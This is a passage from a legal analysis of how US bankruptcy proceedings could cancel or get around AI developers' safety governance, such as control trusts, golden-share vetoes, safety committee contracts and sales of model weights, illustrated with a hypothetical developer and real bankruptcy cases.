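The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Whether it could still do so in Chapter 11 depends largely on a 1986 decision about Johns-Manville, a maker of asbestos products. In *Manville Corp. v. Equity Security Holders Committee (In Re Johns-Manville Corp.)*, the bankruptcy judge, Lifland, wrote that the company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 and called no stockholder meeting for years afterwards. In 1985 its board agreed on a plan with asbestos victims that might have diluted the existing stockholders by 90 per cent or more. A committee of stockholders sued in Delaware to force a meeting, so that they could elect directors who would reconsider the plan, but Lifland barred them from continuing the suit.

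A federal appeals court in New York overturned Lifland's order. Judge Mahoney (1986) wrote for the majority that stockholders keep the right to replace the board during Chapter 11 unless they are guilty of "clear abuse". Putting the whole reorganisation in real jeopardy would be abuse, but wanting a stronger bargaining position or causing a delay would not. Judge Oakes dissented, arguing that a new board would send three years of negotiations back to the start while injured people waited for their money. The majority ordered a fuller hearing, after which Lifland apparently blocked the meeting again, and the stockholders did not get their election.

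A trust may be in a stronger position than those stockholders. As the only holder of its class, it can probably elect a director by signing a document, without asking a court to order a meeting. Its opponents would have to seek an injunction and, under Mahoney's reasoning, prove that the election would do irreparable harm. That might not be hard to prove if the trust wanted new directors to withdraw the company's best-selling model.

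A footnote in the same opinion raises a more serious problem. Mahoney wrote that if Johns-Manville were insolvent, a court would probably be right to deny its stockholders a meeting, because they would no longer have a real stake in the outcome. A trust whose share pays nothing has no financial stake even in a healthy company. The trust could argue that insolvency changes nothing because its interest was never financial, but a judge whose task is to divide up money may not be persuaded. The decision also binds only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and a large AI developer would more likely file in Delaware or California.

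Trustees who expect financial trouble therefore have good reason to fill every seat before the company files for bankruptcy. If a seat is vacant, as one was at Anthropic for much of 2026, creditors could ask the court to keep it vacant until the case ends.

The court can also order the appointment of a bankruptcy trustee, a separate role from the trustees of a purpose trust. The grounds include fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement, or that the appointment would serve creditors and stockholders. The bankruptcy trustee runs the company in place of the board, so the right to elect directors carries very little power. According to a standard legal treatise quoted in Mahoney's opinion, a committee may ask for a trustee when managers are not negotiating a plan in good faith. Creditors could make that argument if Pellworth's four trust-elected directors refused to discuss any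 plan that ended the trust's role.

### How a plan cancels the control share

A Chapter 11 case that does not end in a sale usually ends in a plan, which sets out what each group of creditors and stockholders receives. Suppose Pellworth has grown and borrowed heavily. It is now worth $50 billion but owes $30 billion to lenders with security over its assets and $40 billion to suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

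| Group | Owed | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Unsecured creditors | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Ordinary stockholders | Nothing | Nothing |
| The trust, as holder of the special share | Nothing | Nothing |

The lenders are paid first, in full. That leaves $20 billion, so the unsecured creditors recover half of what they are owed. Pellworth probably cannot find $20 billion in cash, so the plan instead gives these creditors all the shares in the reorganised company. The plan also cancels the old shares, including the trust's, and the former creditors elect the new board.

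The trust cannot vote on this plan because the Bankruptcy Code treats any group that receives nothing as having rejected it. As Mahoney explains, a court can still confirm a plan over a group's objection if at least one group whose rights the plan changes has accepted it, and if the plan is "fair and equitable" and does not discriminate unfairly. The unsecured creditors would accept. Delaware law gives the trust a separate class vote that protects its share from ordinary charter amendments, but the trust could not use that vote to block the plan. The Code allows a plan to amend the charter, and Delaware corporate law lets a company carry out such a plan without a further vote of its directors or stockholders.

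Federal law also requires the new charter to prohibit non-voting shares and to distribute voting power appropriately among the classes that have it. A reorganised Anthropic therefore could not keep its Class N shares in their present form, because they have no general vote. Creditors might also argue that a class that contributed no money should not elect four of seven directors. But the Code also requires directors to be chosen in a way that is consistent with public policy, and an attorney general could argue that public policy favours keeping someone on the board to look after safety.

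The result would differ if Pellworth were worth $75 billion. Creditors would receive the full $70 billion, and stockholders would keep the remaining $5 billion in value and have a say in the plan. The trust could probably still elect directors, and creditors would have no good reason to insist on taking over the company. So the trust's survival could depend on an expert's estimate of the AI developer's value. That estimate could easily vary by $25 billion depending on what the expert assumed about the company's next model, and creditors who want control have an incentive to argue for a low figure.

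### The first draft of the plan

Even when the company is insolvent, the board has a considerable advantage because during the first 120 days only the company can propose a plan, and the court can extend this period. Johns-Manville had kept this exclusive right for three or four years by the time of Mahoney's decision, but Congress has since limited it to 18 months. Pellworth's four trust-elected directors could use that time to propose a plan that gives the trust a new control share.

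They would have to persuade the unsecured creditors. Suppose the creditors think that shares in the reorganised company are worth 10 per cent less if the trust elects most of the board. Their $20 billion of shares would be worth $18 billion, and they would recover 45 per cent of their claims instead of 50. For the group to accept, the creditors who vote in favour must hold at least two-thirds of the amount voted, about $26.7 billion if everyone votes, and make up more than half of those voting. Some might accept the loss, especially suppliers who wanted to keep Pellworth as a customer or who thought that a serious accident would cost them more than $2 billion.

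If the unsecured creditors refused, the directors could not force the arrangement on them, because a plan is not fair and equitable to creditors who reject it if stockholders keep anything on account of their old shares while those creditors are not paid in full. In *Northern Pacific Railway v. Boyd* (1913), the Supreme Court treated shares that were valuable only for the control they carried as something creditors were entitled to. It thereby more or less rejected an argument the trust might make, that a share with no economic value is not worth disputing.

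### Whether a golden share can block the filing

Since a bankruptcy plan can cancel the control share, a drafter might try to prevent a filing by requiring the trust's consent. Courts have mostly considered such vetoes in cases where a lender wanted one.

In 2015, Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, broke its loan covenants. Its lender, the investment fund EIG, agreed to overlook the breach if the company raised $30 million of new equity. EIG also required the company to sell it one of 22,000,001 ownership units for $1 and to change its rules to require every unit holder's approval for a bankruptcy filing. The company filed anyway in May 2016, still owing about $140 million. Its lawyers compared this "golden share" to a director placed on a company's board to block a filing, and argued that whoever holds such a veto must have a duty to act in the company's interests.

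In *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC*, Judge Carey refused to dismiss the bankruptcy case even though EIG had not consented to the filing. He held that EIG's veto was "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to seek bankruptcy protection, and void under federal policy even if state law allowed it. His ruling depended on several facts together. The veto's only purpose was to block a filing, and EIG, its sole holder, had a small stake, was mainly a creditor, and owed no duty to anyone but itself. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Carey found that one of the earlier cases EIG cited in its favour offered little guidance on a share created solely to control a filing, because nobody in that case had examined how the creditor got its shares.

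A purpose trust is not a creditor, and its share has purposes other than blocking a bankruptcy filing, so a federal appeals court in New Orleans might uphold its veto. In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), that court enforced the veto of an investor that had put $15 million into a car-rental company, even though the investor's parent also claimed to be a creditor. The court saw no reason in federal law to deprive a genuine stockholder of its vote.

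In *Pace Industries* (2020), however, Judge Mary Walrath of Delaware's bankruptcy court let a company file for bankruptcy without the consent of its preferred stockholders, who had a veto in the charter and were not creditors. She is a single trial judge and ruled from the bench, so other judges need not follow her decision. But OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations and could file there, so it is unwise for either company's oversight body to rely on such a veto.

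Even a valid veto would only delay things. It prevents the company from filing but does not prevent three unpaid creditors from doing so.

### Independent directors instead of a veto

Lenders often instead have the borrower put an asset, such as a shopping mall, into a special-purpose entity, a company that owns nothing else. The entity cannot file for bankruptcy unless an independent director agrees. Buchanan's *When a "Golden Share Veto" is Trumped by Federal Public Policy* suggests that this arrangement probably survives Carey's ruling, because the director owes duties to the company. In 2016, an Illinois court held that a creditor's power to block a filing was void because the person with the vote owed the company no duty, according to Weil's *All that glitters golden share can't dismiss bankruptcy*.

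The director's vote is valid because the director owes a duty to the company, but that duty also makes the vote less useful to whoever wanted the director there. General Growth Properties, a large shopping mall owner, filed for bankruptcy in 2009 with hundreds of its subsidiaries. Many of the malls were profitable, and their lenders had expected the independent directors to keep them out of bankruptcy. Shortly before the filing, General Growth replaced some of those directors with people who understood bankruptcy better, and it told the old directors only afterwards. The lenders asked the court to dismiss the cases as filed in bad faith. The court refused, holding that the directors owed their duty to the company and its stockholders and could consider the needs of the whole group.

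An AI developer could put its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, into such an entity. If only a safety trust could choose and replace the independent director, the parent could not repeat what General Growth did. The director would still have to vote for bankruptcy if that was clearly best for the entity.

Directors whom a trust elects to the main board have a similar advantage. A court has little reason to object if Pellworth's four directors decide in good faith, after considering the creditors' interests, that filing for bankruptcy is a bad idea, but much more if the trust, which owes those creditors nothing, withholds its consent.

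### What the law protects in a nonprofit

The Bankruptcy Code gives nonprofits protections that businesses don't get. Most of these apply to a "corporation that is not a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation", which covers a typical charity. They would help the OpenAI Foundation if it got into financial trouble itself, but probably not if OpenAI Group did.

| Section | What it does for a nonprofit | The Foundation | OpenAI Group |
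|---|---|---|---|
| 303(a) | Creditors cannot force it into bankruptcy | Protected | Not protected |
| 363(d) | It can sell property only as the ordinary law on charities allows | Protected | Not protected |
| 541(f) | A tax-exempt charity's property can go to a non-charity only on the terms that would apply outside bankruptcy | Protected, if it keeps its tax exemption | Not protected |
| 1129(a)(16) | A plan must respect the ordinary law on transfers by nonprofits | Protected | Not protected |

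OpenAI Group has a charitable parent and a public purpose, but its investors expect a profit, so a court would almost certainly treat it as commercial.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group depends on its Class N shares. The Foundation's creditors could not force it into bankruptcy, and any sale of the shares would have to satisfy charity law. But if OpenAI Group owed too much money, its bankruptcy plan could cancel the shares without transferring any of the Foundation's property to anyone. The Foundation would still exist and keep its charitable mission, but it would no longer control the company.

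Anthropic's trust is unlikely to go bankrupt itself. The Bankruptcy Code generally allows only business trusts to file, and a trust that exists to hold one share and elect directors probably doesn't qualify. It presumably also has few debts. Neither fact would protect it if Anthropic were insolvent.

### Could OpenAI drop its safety committee's contract?

The Safety and Security Committee's approval right over OpenAI Group comes from a contract, and companies in Chapter 11 can often get out of contracts. The Bankruptcy Code lets a company "reject" an executory contract, which is roughly one under which both sides still have important duties. The court normally approves the rejection if the company has a sensible business reason.

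OpenAI has not published the committee's contract, so it is uncertain whether the contract would qualify as executory. OpenAI Group clearly has continuing duties under it, such as obtaining approval and supplying staff. If the Foundation also has real duties, such as reviewing models within a certain time, OpenAI Group could probably reject the contract. If the Foundation has none, the contract may not be executory, but OpenAI Group could still stop performing and leave the Foundation with a claim for damages.

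Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it but does not erase it, so a licensee can generally go on using rights it already has. The Supreme Court held this in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), as Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains. The Foundation could argue that its approval right survives in the same way. But unlike a licensee, who can use its rights without the bankrupt company's help, the committee needs OpenAI Group to submit models and obey its decisions. A court is unlikely to force a company to keep performing a contract it has rejected.

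The Foundation would be left with a claim for money, and the loss of a veto over dangerous models is hard to value in dollars. If a court put the damages at $100 million and unsecured creditors recovered half of what they were owed, the Foundation would receive $50 million but would not regain its veto.

Commercial partners would be better protected. Under section 365(n) of the Code, a company that licenses intellectual property from a bankrupt firm can keep its licence after rejection if it continues to pay royalties. Baker Donelson thinks this probably covers model weights protected as trade secrets. Depending on its contract, a partner such as Microsoft might therefore keep its access to OpenAI's models even after the safety committee lost its authority over them.

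OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety matters. A company in bankruptcy cannot reject its charter as it can a contract, so the rule would probably last until a bankruptcy plan replaced the charter. For some months, directors might be legally bound to put safety first while the committee meant to check them had no enforceable veto.

### What an attorney general could still do

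Filing for bankruptcy does not stop a state from enforcing its public health, safety and consumer protection laws, although the state usually cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy case. California could therefore probably continue its lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident and seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. The Foundation would still be outside bankruptcy and bound by its promises to California.

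The promises about control might offer less protection. The Foundation must notify California before it consents to losing control, but this requirement may not apply if a court cancels the shares over the Foundation's objection. Attorney General Rob Bonta would hardly need the notice, since the case would be public, but he would be one of many objectors.

The Character.AI case gives some idea of what objectors can achieve. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of its users' chats. At their urging, the court ordered that an ombudsman be appointed to examine how the sale would affect privacy. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also objected to the leading bidder, whose owners were unknown, and withdrew their objections only after the bidder's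 backer was revealed to be the venture fund Octave. Character.AI has said the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

The judge allowed the sale effort to go ahead over the states' objections, but he did not approve legal releases that Disney and Character.AI's former employees had negotiated, as Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports. On 3 December the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked to delay the final hearing by seven days, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

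Section 959(b) may help the states less in a sale than in a reorganisation. It covers companies that manage and operate property, and courts have disagreed about whether it applies to a company that is only selling off its assets.

### Selling the models without the mission

A company in Chapter 11 can sell its assets long before it has a plan. With the court's approval, the buyer can often take them free of other people's claims and interests. A sale may be worse for an oversight body than a plan, because it is faster and does not have to meet the tests for confirming one.

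Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI's contract with its buyer lists AI models and their parameters among the assets, along with the apps, the website and the users' chats. The states said the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. It first offered $10 million and won with a bid worth about $32 million in total, including $24.7 million in cash. The court scheduled the final hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales by about the end of that month, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The sales would then close less than three months after the filing.

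A charter binds the company that adopted it, not whoever buys the company's property. If Pellworth sold its weights in bankruptcy, the buyer would have no duty to follow Pellworth's mission. The trust would keep its share and could still elect four directors, but the company's main asset would be the money from the sale, most of which would go to creditors. The OpenAI Foundation has a right to approve sales of OpenAI Group's material assets, but courts regularly approve bankruptcy sales without a stockholder vote, and they might approve one without the Foundation's consent too.

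The best argument for attaching conditions comes from privacy law. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, it held the data of about 15 million people. Under the Bankruptcy Code, a company that has told customers it will not pass on their personal information must either keep that promise when it sells the data or have an ombudsman review the sale and the court approve it. More than two dozen states sued to stop 23andMe from selling the data without each customer's consent. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction at $256 million, but TTAM, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then bid $305 million. TTAM promised to honour the existing privacy policy and customers' right to delete their data, and the court approved the sale in June 2025.

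No similar rule covers a promise to release AI models only when they are safe. A judge could still ask a buyer to make such promises, and the board could prefer a bidder that offered them. But directors would find it hard to justify accepting much less money for creditors in exchange for those promises. If one buyer offered Pellworth $50 billion without conditions and another offered $45 billion and a safety committee, choosing the second would cut the unsecured creditors' recovery from $20 billion to $15 billion.

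In 23andMe's bankruptcy, the buyer with a mission also made the highest offer, so the court didn't have to weigh its mission against a higher bid. A safety-minded nonprofit could likewise bid for a bankrupt frontier developer, but it would need tens of billions of dollars. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is stock in OpenAI Group, which would be worth little or nothing by the time the company's models were for sale, so the foundation would probably lack the money to buy them, though it is otherwise an obvious candidate.

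A lender with security over the models has another advantage at auction, because it can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. Pellworth's secured lenders could offer up to $30 billion without raising any money. They might then resell the models within weeks.

Models are also easy to copy. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and a different buyer is taking the platform. After a similar pair of deals at a frontier developer, two companies might have the same powerful model, and the original oversight body would have no authority over either.

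Researchers can also resign during a bankruptcy, and the court can't stop them, though it can stop creditors from taking the company's computers. By the time the judge considered the Disney deal, 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence. Dick (2026) observes in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* that an AI company's value can depend on unfinished technology and the people who know how to develop it. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

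### When an investor goes bankrupt instead

An investor's bankruptcy is much less dangerous, because it changes who owns some of the developer's shares but not the developer's charter. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before they collapsed in November 2022. The people running the bankruptcy sold the stake, roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic, in two rounds in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds.

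The shares carried no votes, so the buyers gained no power over Anthropic's board or its trust. Anthropic also seems to have had some influence over who could buy, since CNBC reported in March 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds.

The same sale could have more effect today. If a partner that held many of Anthropic's Class N shares went bankrupt, an unaffiliated buyer of those shares would generally get votes the partner never had. The sale would not affect the trust's seats or Founder LLC's majority. At OpenAI Group, where stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, a bankrupt investor's shares could matter more if they went to somebody hostile to the Foundation.

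### Drafting choices that would hold up better

It is better to put a safety veto in the charter than in a contract, because a company in bankruptcy cannot reject its charter. A charter provision would protect the OpenAI committee's approval right until a bankruptcy plan or sale took effect, but probably not afterward.

A stronger option is for the oversight body to own the models. If the OpenAI Foundation held the weights and licensed them to OpenAI Group on condition that the safety committee approved each release, OpenAI Group's creditors could reach only the licence. A bankrupt company usually cannot transfer such a licence without the owner's consent, though the law is less settled for trade secrets than for patents and copyrights. Nonprofit protections would also cover the weights, which now belong to a business. But investors and lenders would be funding a company that did not own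 its main product, so they would probably demand much better terms, if they agreed at all. The arrangement would also have to be in place early, because a court can undo transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return.

The oversight body could instead become a creditor. A trust that held more than a third of Pellworth's unsecured debt, or over $13.3 billion of the $40 billion outstanding, could prevent the unsecured creditors as a group from accepting a plan it disliked. The court could still impose the plan if another group of creditors accepted it. With that much money at stake, the trust would also have the same reason as any other creditor to want the next model released.

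Lenders could agree at the outset to support only reorganisation plans that keep the trust's board seats, and bind anyone who later bought their loans to do the same. Suppliers, landlords and people who had won lawsuits against the company would not be parties to that agreement. Lenders can also usually change such terms by a majority or supermajority vote, and funds that specialise in troubled debt often buy enough of a company's loans to control the vote.

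California's frontier AI law could provide some of the protection. A buyer that went on to develop Pellworth's models might itself have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and no bankruptcy plan could cancel that duty. But the law does not require the buyer to let anyone outside management stop a release, and a buyer that only ran the existing models might not count as a frontier developer.
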